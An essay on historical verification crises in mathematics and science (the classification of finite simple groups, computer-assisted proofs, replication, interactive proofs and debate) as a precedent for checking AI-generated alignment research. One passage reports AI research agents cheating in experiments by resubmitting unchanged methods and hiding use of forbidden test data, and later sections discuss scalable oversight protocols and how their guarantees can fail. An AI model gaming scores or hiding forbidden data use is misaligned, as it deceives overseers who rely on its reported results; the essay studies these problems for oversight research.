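# Verification crises in mathematics and science as a precedent for checking AI research

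## What it means to check a result, and why AI research raises the question

Verification means finding out whether a claimed result is correct. Mathematicians verify a theorem mostly by reading its proof. Scientists verify a finding by recalculating the reported numbers or by running the experiment again. The verification lag is the time between the announcement of a result and its reliable confirmation or refutation. For most results, nobody pays much attention to this lag.

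In a few episodes, though, the lag grew long enough to trouble a whole field. Group theorists announced a complete list of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, based on a proof spread over hundreds of articles. Few specialists could follow Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers. The proofs of the four colour theorem (four colours suffice for any flat map) and the Kepler conjecture (on the densest way to stack spheres) relied on computer calculations too long for anyone to check by hand. In psychology and some other sciences, teams that repeated published experiments often failed to get the published result. These episodes are also useful as precedents now that AI systems have begun to produce more proofs and experiments than people can examine.

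### Three questions in one

"Has anyone checked it?" combines three questions. Is the argument or finding correct? Does it establish the claim that people take it to establish? Does anyone understand why it holds and what else follows from it?

The answers can differ even in a very small case. Suppose a programmer computes n² + n + 41 for every n from 0 to 39, tests whether each value is prime, and finds that all forty are. That result is correct, and anyone with a computer can confirm it in a second. If the programmer then claims that the formula always produces primes, the forty values do not establish that claim, and it is false, because at n = 40 the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. The program also doesn't explain why the first forty values are all prime. The reason involves how numbers factorize when the square root of −163 is allowed. Rerunning the program would make the forty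 values more certain but would not reveal this reason.

Serious work can also contain a correct result that doesn't support the wider claim. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The theorem tacitly assumes that the natural numbers start at 1. An AI system that counts 0 as a natural number can "disprove" it, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and a computer will certify every step of the disproof, even though the statement it disproves is not the one Fermat's theorem intends.

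For an experimental counterpart there is Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong AI model under the supervision of a weak one. The score was 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reached the best performance of which it was capable. Two human researchers got to 0.23 in seven days; the copies of Claude got to 0.97 in five more. But when Anthropic tried the best method on a much larger model, with the training system it uses for its products, the improvement was not statistically significant. The 0.97 still stands as a measurement. What it does not establish is that Claude had found a generally better way to supervise strong models. (The follow-up is no refutation of that either, since Anthropic tried only one method and scored it simply.)

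Understanding can be missing even where correctness is not in doubt. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős that already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to judge. Tao thinks a community should next "digest" a correct result, by which he means understand it, explain it and build on it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even after a computer has verified it.

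Whether that is too strict depends on what the result is for. An engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true can manage without the explanation. Someone who wants to know whether a safety method will keep working on a more capable AI system probably needs the explanation, because a good score on the current system can't be extrapolated to a more capable one without some idea of why the method worked.

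### How mathematicians and scientists check

In mathematics, the official check is the referee, an expert who examines a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, to describe what referees do. Usually a single referee judges whether the proofs are correct, which takes eight to ten hours on average but sometimes weeks. Few referees read line by line. Most look for the steps where the difficulty must lie, study those closely and skip steps that seem plausible. They rarely find a fatal error. Far more often they find a gap they cannot follow, which the author then tries to fill. A paper is typically published in a journal more than a year after it appears online, and one interviewee described the benefit of the wait as "a bit of certainty".

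Much of the remaining checking happens in seminars and in later use. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, observed that people are not very good at checking the formal correctness of a proof but quite good at detecting where it might be weak. Seminars make use of this skill because listeners can question the speaker about the step that bothers them. Errors that get past these checks tend to surface when somebody tries to build on the theorem, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that this is often the author. But later use does not always test a proof, because a mathematician can develop related results without having gone through the original proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) therefore treats technical review and uptake separately.

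Since the late twentieth century, mathematicians have also been able to check proofs mechanically. A formal proof is written in a logical language, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Proof assistants, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL Light and Lean, are software for writing and checking such proofs. A small part of the software, called the kernel, determines whether a proof is accepted, so a fault elsewhere should not let a false proof through. The obstacle has been the labour of formalization, which means turning an ordinary written proof into a formal one. Klowden and Tao estimate that this takes five to ten times as much effort as writing the original proof, though AI systems are taking over more of the work. The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to read that statement and judge whether it matches the intended theorem,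 as the Fermat example shows.

The evidence for an experimental paper lies in a laboratory that the referee will not visit, so science relies more on repeating the work. Usage varies between fields, but *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), from the US National Academies, defines reproduction as running the original data and code again to see whether the reported numbers come out, and replication as repeating a study with new data to see whether the finding holds. A reproduction should often match almost digit for digit, but a successful one is still weak evidence for the finding, since faulty code gives the same wrong number every time. The outcome of a replication is seldom as clear. The new result may agree with the old one only to a degree, and a failure may point to error, bias or fraud in the original, or to an unsuspected condition on which the effect depends. The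 Academies treat whether a finding carries over to other settings and populations as a separate question.

### Why the matter is urgent

Automated alignment research uses AI systems to do most of the research on making AI systems safe and obedient to human intentions. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, includes running experiments, the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and directly making a particular system better behaved. Some developers have high hopes for it. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that automation becomes increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace with AI that has begun to build itself. Others are unconvinced. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the companies' plans nebulous.

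On either view, the hope depends on people being able to tell good output from bad, and the amount of output is growing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that language models can now carry out research projects. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that the company's AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work. That figure measures the volume of work, but work that nobody can assess may be useless to a safety team, or harmful if it is wrong and the team relies on it.

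Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents at a time worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the team paid human researchers. The agents produced far more methods than a person could have checked by rerunning them, so the team had each agent describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and had another AI model compare the paper with the code. AI monitoring also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the team excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others had hidden their use of forbidden test data. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor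 recognized. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that the same may not hold for future models.

That April, Anthropic had drawn the general conclusion that once AI systems can easily generate and test ideas, evaluation could become the bottleneck in alignment research. Over time, it said, the ideas might become so hard for people to verify that the result would be an "alien science".

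### The argument from precedent

Nobody has yet had to check a large body of research produced by systems more capable than its checkers. History is one of the few sources of evidence about how that might go, and researchers already use it this way. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists wrongly supposed to carry light, as an example of how unreliable expert judgement can be. They add that repeated testing corrected such errors well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. The argument from precedent has roughly these steps.

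1. In past episodes in which results outran the people able to check them, the verification lag ran to years or longer, and in the meantime others relied on work that turned out to be wrong or incomplete.
2. Particular features of the work lengthened the lag, such as sheer length, a shortage of competent readers, dependence on computation, and the cost of repeating an experiment. Particular practices shortened it, such as formal proof and the sharing of data and code.
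3. Research by AI systems has those features to at least the same degree, and the same practices would help with it.
4. Therefore, unless people adopt such practices in time, verification of AI research will lag as well, and people will act on safety results before anyone knows whether they are correct.

This is an argument by analogy, so its conclusion could be false even if all its premises are true. It also has two weak points.

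One is the way the cases were selected, which bears on the first two premises. Historians and mathematicians remember the episodes that went badly or dragged on. Greiffenhagen notes that a serious mistake in a leading journal becomes a story that people tell, and takes this as a sign that such mistakes are fairly rare. A list of famous crises therefore makes checking look worse than it is, because it leaves out the many papers that somebody confirmed without difficulty. It also leaves out the errors that nobody found because nobody used the paper, which has the opposite effect. We can't tell from the case histories which distortion is larger. The evidence about AI has a similar problem. Tao points out that people announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts.

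The remedy is to fix the sample before anyone knows the outcome. A project called First Proof did this when it gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online and had experts referee the answers. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Large replication studies in science do the same when they choose experiments by a rule set beforehand. Celebrated cases are picked after their outcomes are known, so they can show step by step how a check failed or succeeded, but not how often checks do either.

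The other weak point is the resemblance that the third premise depends on. Referees save time by relying on cues that fit human authors, such as a reputation for care or sudden vagueness where the argument gets hard. Klowden and Tao call the overall impression a "smell" and warn that AI-written mathematics can look immaculate while containing elementary mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also argue that systems with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes, so ten papers that agree may provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would. If they are right, checking AI research will be harder than the historical record suggests.

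Other differences make AI research easier to check. An AI system can be made to write its proof in Lean, or to hand over all of its code and logs, which is work that few human authors would have taken on. Mathematicians have also adapted to unfamiliar kinds of proof before. Klowden and Tao recall that the first large computer-assisted proofs were controversial until their authors learned to supply code that others could rerun, and to confine the computation to clearly stated lemmas that a reader could examine separately.

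## Why checking can be easier than producing, and when it is not

People can often recognize a right answer that they could not have found. Any plan for supervising researchers more capable than the supervisor depends on this, and computer scientists have described fairly precisely when checking an answer is easier than finding one.

### Hard to find, quick to check

Suppose someone at Facebook wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Lance Fortnow uses this example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But anyone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking up all 44,850 pairs, which takes a fraction of a second.

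The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems like this one. Whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence (here the list of names) that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The class P consists of the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without such evidence. It is still unknown whether P and NP differ, but Anthropic has proved an algebraic counterpart of the claim that they do, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ and doubts that anyone, human or machine, will prove it in his lifetime.

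Formal proofs follow the same pattern. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the lines one at a time, in total time roughly proportional to the proof's length. The relationship is only rough because some proof assistants allow a single line to stand for a long calculation. But the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P = NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long.

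When the question is whether something exists, checking is easier than producing only if the answer is yes. A list of names shows that there is a group of 300 people who are all friends with each other, but no known kind of short evidence can always show that there isn't one. Many claims about AI safety are also about absence, such as the claim that no user will ever trick a model into helping with a weapon. No transcript can prove that claim, although a transcript of a user succeeding would disprove it.

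AI systems now find difficult proofs without any general method for solving NP problems. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns worst cases and how running times grow as inputs get larger. P ≠ NP could be true even if existing software copes well with the problems people care about. A theoretical breakthrough can also make no practical difference. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard NP problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The new algorithm doesn't help with several other famous NP problems, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. So the theory explains why checking can take much less work than finding,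 but nobody can use it to work out how the two compare for a particular piece of research.

### Where the asymmetry gives out

A proof can be checked quickly only if it is short, and some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. Suppose a computer could calculate, from the length of any theorem, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. It could then determine whether a statement is a theorem by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement, at least in a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic. So for any limit calculated this way, some theorem's shortest proof is longer.

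In the same year Kurt Gödel announced the speed-up theorem, a related result that stronger axioms can shorten some proofs by an enormous factor. One example is the sentence "this sentence has no proof in ordinary arithmetic of fewer than a trillion symbols". If it had such a proof, the axioms of arithmetic would contradict each other, so if arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. That argument takes two lines, but it relies on the consistency of arithmetic, which the axioms of arithmetic cannot prove. The sentence can also be proved from those axioms alone, by checking every shorter candidate proof, but that proof has at least a trillion symbols.

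I would not expect such sentences to trouble anyone checking AI research.

Anyone who produces a proof has to write it down, so a checker with a comparable computer can process all of it. The speed-up theorem matters more if an AI system offers a short proof from unfamiliar axioms, because someone then has to decide whether to believe the axioms, and a proof kernel cannot check that.

A more ordinary problem is that the statement being checked may not match the intended theorem, as in the "disproof" of Fermat's last theorem that counts 0 as a natural number. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch worries more about such mismatches than about bugs in Lean. He cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that a Lean formalization may not match the written proof. For the exponential-time hypothesis, Szeider checked the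 Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

Most research claims have no formal statement. "This training method makes models more honest," for example, does not follow from axioms by fixed rules. Researchers disagree about whether alignment research is easy to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to prose. A reviewer has to pick out the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and judge whether the evidence supports the claims. Every later reader who wants to verify the paper has to repeat this work.

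### Backlogs and undetected errors

Even when each check is easier than the work behind it, a field can run short of checkers. Suppose λ results arrive each year and experts can check μ. If λ is larger than μ, the backlog grows by λ − μ every year. If a field has 200 referees who can each spare 50 hours a year, and each check takes ten hours, about what Greiffenhagen's interviewees reported for a mathematics paper, then μ is 1,000. If 1,200 results arrive each year, the backlog after five years is 1,000, and a new result waits a year to be checked. If AI doubles the arrivals to 2,400 and checking gets no faster, the backlog after five years is 7,000 and the wait is seven years.

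The backlog can build up inside published papers instead of in a visible queue. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, and it drew on more than 20,000 reviewers. A conference has to decide by a fixed date, so reviewers who run short of time can look less closely and let unchecked claims through. Zong and Zhang call the accumulation of unresolved claims "verification debt". The model exaggerates the problem in one respect, because many results never matter to anyone else and λ should count only those that somebody wants to rely on.

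A longer proof is also more likely to contain an error that its checkers miss. If a proof has n steps, and each independently has a chance p of containing such an error, the chance of at least one undetected error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1%, that chance is about 39% for 500 steps and more than 99% for 5,000. To reduce it to 1% for 500 steps, p would have to fall to about 0.002%. A second reader who catches nine in ten of the errors that the first reader missed would reduce the 39% to about 5%, but only if the two tend to miss different errors. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI systems with similar training.

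The 39% is the chance of a slip somewhere in the proof. The chance that the theorem is false is smaller, since authors can repair many slips. A kernel applies the same rules to every step, so the main remaining risks are a faulty kernel or a wrong statement, and neither grows much with the number of steps.

How much false work enters the literature also depends on what people submit. Let c be the share of submissions that are correct and m the share of incorrect ones that reviewers fail to catch, and assume that reviewers accept everything correct. The share of accepted results that are false is then (1 − c)m / (c + (1 − c)m). (A well-known formula for the share of published findings that are true rests on similar arithmetic.)

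| Correct submissions | False share if reviewers miss 30% of errors | If they miss 10% | If they miss 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 23% | 9% | 1% |
| 20% | 55% | 29% | 4% |

Reviewers who miss 30% of false results can keep a literature mostly correct as long as 80% of submissions are correct. If only 20% of submissions are correct, reviewers who are just as careful will accept more false results than true ones. AI could therefore make the literature less reliable by lowering the share of correct submissions, even if reviewing gets no worse. It could also make the literature more reliable, if AI-written work is correct more often than human work.

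*NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of discovery by AI, adds costs to a model of this kind. When verifying a candidate result costs much more than generating it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates people can afford to verify. Suppose each candidate costs $10 to generate and $990 to verify. A budget of $100,000 pays for 100 candidates, and making generation free would raise the number only to 101.

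### Proof as a social process

All these models treat a check as an event that either catches an error or misses it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem gradually. They quoted an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone ignores. For the rest, confidence builds as the author explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and satisfies the referees, and as readers put the proof in their own terms, generalize it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields.

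In one of their stories, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the mistake in the other's. The evidence favored neither side until a third group produced another proof that agreed with the American one.

The paper criticized program verification, which means formally proving that software meets its specification. It argued that such proofs are long and shallow. Nobody would choose to read one or borrow an idea from it, so no community would ever refine them, and people could only believe them blindly or not at all. De Millo and colleagues also raised objections that would apply even to proofs people did read. Somebody has to turn an informal requirement into a formal specification, and that step cannot itself be formal. Programmers also revise the program and the specification in light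 of each other, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. Against automating the proofs, they cited Albert Meyer's calculation that a computer able to decide a simple set of formulas of up to a thousand bits would fill the observable universe, even with components the size of a proton.

Some replies were heated. Dijkstra, a pioneer of program proofs, wondered whether attachment to the programming language APL explained the "venom" of an earlier version of the paper. Leslie Lamport argued in a letter to the editor of the same journal that the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions from them. He thought it offered a false choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a form of verification that only its most naive supporters defended.

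The prediction that program verification was "bound to fail" has not held up. Lipton (2019), in *a polemical overreach*, quotes the computer scientist Harry Lewis as saying that hardware designers now use verification techniques widely. Meyer's calculation mattered less than it seemed to, because it concerned a machine that decides formulas unaided, whereas a proof assistant only has to check a proof that someone supplies. AI now does much of the work of supplying those proofs. In 2022 Fortnow thought the field was a long way from an AI system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them. By November 2026, he wrote, AI models were finding the proofs themselves.

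The charge of blind faith is also weaker than it was. Few people will read a machine-checked proof of 20,000 lines, but many can study the kernel that checked it and use that kernel on other proofs. Their trust in it grows through much the same social process that De Millo and colleagues described for theorems. But what De Millo and colleagues said about specifications and understanding still holds. Gasarch expects people to eventually read the new AI proofs and write enlightening versions of them.

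### Questioning a stronger prover

A checker who cannot follow an argument may still be able to test the person making it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as one in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier. The verifier should accept a true claim, and should reject a false one with high probability whatever the prover does.

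In a standard illustration, a prover tells a verifier who cannot distinguish red from green that two balls differ in colour. The verifier holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the prover could only guess, and would answer correctly in all 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even without being able to see the difference.

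A theorem that Adi Shamir published in 1992, IP = PSPACE, implies that this technique lets an efficient verifier check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the solution takes. That includes claims of absence, such as the claim that no group of 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another. But the theorem requires a mathematical description of the whole computation. Whether a legal contract is well drafted depends on human judgement, which can only be modelled as an oracle, a black box that gives answers but can't be inspected. IP = PSPACE does not carry over to computations that consult an arbitrary oracle.

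Debate avoids this problem by adding a second prover. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces through the function, and the dispute narrows to what a single library call does, and then to which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

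Chen, Kalai and Xi point out that debate works only if the two systems have the right incentives and equal computing ability, and one of them argues for the truth. Even an honest debater can lose to an obfuscated argument, in which the opponent breaks an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the false one. Obfuscated arguments have arisen in experiments as well as in theory.

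Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to change what the second debater does. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and argue that Bob's figure is too high or too low. If she has hidden an error so well that she can't locate it either, she can't show that his low figures are wrong, and he wins. The price is a requirement of stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities must not overturn the conclusion. A correct argument that is too delicate loses. (The theory of checking has needed some checking of its own: an earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which left an error in its main theorem, and Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it.)

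*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that makes honesty the best strategy for each debater on every question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob finds a wrong one about a quarter of the time by picking at random. If she says only 50 do, one wrong paper would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object instead that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses the debate.

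If the chance of success is one in four at each of three levels of subclaims, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 300 debates expose it with 99% probability. Examining every subclaim at the bottom level would take nearly a million checks. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

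A long mathematical proof is about as sensitive to a single error as an argument can be. If all 500 steps have to be right and one is wrong, checking one step at random has a 1 in 500 chance of finding the error. Unless Bob already knows where the error is, these protocols are much better suited to redundant evidence, such as many studies that point the same way, than to chains of deduction.

Methods that do without a truthful debater need redundancy too. Chen, Kalai and Xi use a single prover and require the computation to be robust, meaning that changing a small share of the oracle's answers would not change the result. The verifier can then check a sample of the answers. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the work by relying on the ability of whoever runs an AI system to save its state, ask a question, restore that state and ask another.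 The system can't fit its second answer to its first because it has no record of the first. In a small experiment with a classifier of handwritten digits as the oracle, the verifier typically needed about 76 queries, compared with up to 67 million for the full computation. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere that the restoration doesn't erase. All of these protocols assume the judge's answers are correct, so they offer no protection against a mistake the judge would make on the final, narrow question.

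### Cheap to produce, costly to check

Ma argues that the time, expertise and data needed to produce a plausible paper used to keep a good deal of unreliable work from reaching reviewers, and that AI has weakened this filter without making verification comparably easier. In terms of the table above, the share of correct submissions falls while reviewers miss as many errors as before. Ma adds that filtering can continue only while the effort needed to verify one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within the community's capacity. This is the backlog model with μ expressed in hours of work.

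Ma doubts that better AI will be enough to restore the balance, because paper mills and careless authors can keep using weaker systems, and because a better generator multiplies output while a better verifier must still check each item. The second reason is not entirely convincing, since people can also run many copies of an AI checker, and one machine check of a formal proof can serve every later reader. Ma's evidence that automatic checking is weak comes from error-detection benchmarks, whose results go out of date quickly.

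The argument is stronger where a check depends on waiting or on scarce expertise. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies these as the two factors that drive up the cost of verification, while cheaper computing drives down the cost of automation. It predicts that economic pressure will lead people to deploy unverified work rather than wait for it to be checked. This prediction comes from a model, not from measurements, but it would explain why a growing backlog might cause no visible delay.

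Ma proposes that authors accompany each paper with a "blueprint", a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that a checker can examine one link at a time. Zong and Zhang propose recording the checks that researchers already make in private, grading them by depth from a brief note to a full replication, and directing scarce experts to claims that are uncertain, consequential and neglected. A blueprint, like a Lean proof, moves work from the checker to the producer. That makes sense when the producer is an AI system whose labour is cheap, although a system that can write a misleading paper can presumably also draw a misleading blueprint.

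## The classification of finite simple groups

A large gap in the proof of the classification of finite simple groups stayed open for more than two decades because very few people were able to fill it. Yet at ten hours per paper, a single full-time referee could get through the proof's 500 articles in under three years. The backlog model misses this shortage of qualified people because it counts every expert's hour equally.

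### What the theorem says

A group is a collection of transformations in which performing any two in turn gives another member, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. A subgroup N is normal if gng⁻¹ belongs to N for every n in N and every g in the whole group. If a group has a normal subgroup other than itself and the identity, it breaks down into two smaller groups, much as a composite number factorizes. A simple group has no such subgroup. The rotations of the cube break down into simple groups with 2, 2, 2 and 3 elements, but the 60 rotations of a regular icosahedron form a simple group. According to *Digital Finite Group Theory* (2026), it is the smallest simple group in which the order of the transformations can affect the result.

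The theorem states that every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the rotations of a regular seven-sided figure;
- an alternating group, which consists of the rearrangements of five or more objects that an even number of swaps can produce;
- a group of Lie type, from one of sixteen infinite families built mostly out of matrices over finite number systems;
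- one of 26 sporadic groups, which fit into no family. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

Anyone who discovers a finite simple group can exhibit it. The hard part of the theorem is proving that there are none beyond those it lists.

### A proof in 500 articles

The strategy goes back to Richard Brauer, who in 1954 proposed studying a simple group through its involutions, the elements that undo themselves when applied a second time. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that every simple group except the cyclic ones of odd order contains an involution. The elements that commute with an involution form a smaller group, called its centralizer, and group theorists can often work out the whole group from it. So they asked which groups could be centralizers in a simple group, and then which simple groups had them. They found several sporadic groups this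 way. Ronan recounts in *The Classification of the finite simple groups* that after each discovery, people had to check whether the new group could itself appear in the centralizer of an involution in a still unknown group.

In the early 1970s Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme for completing the classification. He came closest to managing the project, but nobody assigned the work or kept a central record of results. Around 1980 he estimated the proof at 5,000 to 10,000 pages in 300 to 500 papers. By 1994 the estimate had risen to 10,000 to 15,000 pages, and Axiom now puts it at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

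*Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, by Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, draws on Alma Steingart's 2012 history of the project. In her account, the collaboration depended on personal contact. Mathematicians visited each other, exchanged graduate students and circulated preprints, and those outside this network found it hard to contribute. Trust in authors also replaced some of the checking. Paul Fong, reviewing a 260-page paper that Gorenstein had written with two colleagues, said that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein made a similar admission about a 1969 paper by John Walter, and when asked about it in a 1981 interview, he replied that the referee couldn't follow it either.

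Everyone involved knew that the papers contained mistakes, and Walter in particular had a reputation for making them. Group theorists called most of these errors "local", meaning that a specialist could repair them with known techniques. Steingart argues that this changed what the community meant by a proof, which could now contain errors as long as experts were around to fix them.

### The quasithin gap

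In a book published in 1982, Gorenstein dated the completion of the proof to February 1981. An earlier draft had said August 1980. Later accounts often put the announcement in 1983, as does the Chinese news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (虎嗅网, 2026). The proof was not complete on any of these dates, because the part covering a class called the quasithin groups rested on a manuscript of about 800 pages that had gaps and never appeared in print. Solomon (2001), in *A brief history of the classification of the finite simple groups*, still listed this manuscript, Geoffrey Mason's "Quasithin finite groups", as an unpublished typescript.

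Tanaka (2014) explains in *Interaction between lights and shadows for the quasithin groups* that quasithin groups are the small even case of the classification, which divides simple groups into even and odd, and into small and large. Roughly, an even group resembles a group of matrices over a number system in which 1 + 1 = 0. Its size is measured by its rank. To define the rank, take any subgroup whose number of elements is a power of 2 greater than 1, and consider the elements g of the whole group that map this subgroup to itself under n → gng⁻¹. Among those, choose elements of the same odd prime order that commute with each other and are independent, meaning that none is a product of powers of the others. The rank is the largest number of elements that can be chosen this way, over all such subgroups and all odd primes. An even group is quasithin if its rank is 2 or less. For groups of matrices,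 the rank is usually about one less than the number of rows.

Quasithin groups are hard to classify despite being small, because the standard methods for large groups start from three independent commuting elements of the same order, and a quasithin group does not have three in the places where those methods need them. Tanaka adds that many sporadic groups are quasithin. The quasithin groups were therefore a likely place to find a 27th sporadic group, if one existed.

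There were also "shadows", groups that are not on the list of quasithin simple groups but have subgroups resembling those of groups that are. Groups of 4 × 4 matrices over a number system with four or more elements are too large to be quasithin, but they contain large subgroups, built around 3 × 3 matrices, that are small enough. A mathematician who knows only such a subgroup can't tell which kind of group contains it, and has to do extra work to rule out the larger one.

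The gap also put other parts of the proof in doubt. The proof supposes that some simple group is missing from the list and takes the smallest one. Every simple group inside it must then be known, and the argument uses this constantly. An undiscovered quasithin group could have occurred inside larger groups, including those of odd type, and the arguments about those groups would have failed as well.

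The manuscript's author worked through possible configurations and showed that each led to a contradiction, so a mistake that produced a false contradiction would have looked like success. Such mistakes had happened before. Ronan quotes John Conway, who wrote in 1980 that mathematicians constructed quite a large number of groups after somebody had supposedly proved them impossible. Conway and David Wales themselves had a disproof of the Rudvalis group's existence on a single sheet of paper. They studied it for several days without finding the mistake, then put it aside and constructed the group another way. Conway worried that somebody might have "disproved" a similar group that they had no strong reason to believe in.

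Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith started again and classified the quasithin groups in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages, finding no new group. Solomon had written that their theorem would probably appear in 2001 or 2002. In Solomon (2018), *Afterword to the article "A brief history of the classification"*, he recalls that the number theorist Serge Lang telephoned to scold him, arguing that nobody can say a theorem will be proved until it is. The volumes came out in 2004, 21 years after the date usually given for the announcement of the classification.

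### Relying on the theorem in the meantime

Mathematicians used the classification without waiting for its proof to be settled. In 1981 Fein, Kantor and Schacher used it to prove a result about permutations. If a finite group of permutations of two or more objects can move any object to the place of any other, then it contains a permutation that leaves no object in place and whose order is a power of a prime. This result is equivalent to a basic fact in number theory. In 1993 Fried, Guralnick and Saxl used the classification to sort a type of permutation group that arises in the study of polynomials over finite fields. Solomon also mentions that every finite simple group can be generated by two of its elements. Without the classification, nobody knows how to prove even that some fixed number of elements is enough for all of them.

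A typical proof that uses the classification goes through the list of finite simple groups and checks each entry. It depends on the list being complete, but not on how anyone proved that. So when Aschbacher and Smith found no new quasithin group, the results built on the classification needed no revision. If there had been a 27th sporadic group, someone would have had to check one more entry in each proof, and some theorems would probably have survived. This limited the damage that relying on an unfinished proof could do, and many other kinds of research have no such limit.

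Most experts also thought that any gap could be repaired. Feit wrote in 1983 that errors were likely to be oversights that known methods could correct, and that none would lead to new simple groups. Gorenstein thought so because so many people had worked on the problem from so many directions that every significant configuration must have come up repeatedly.

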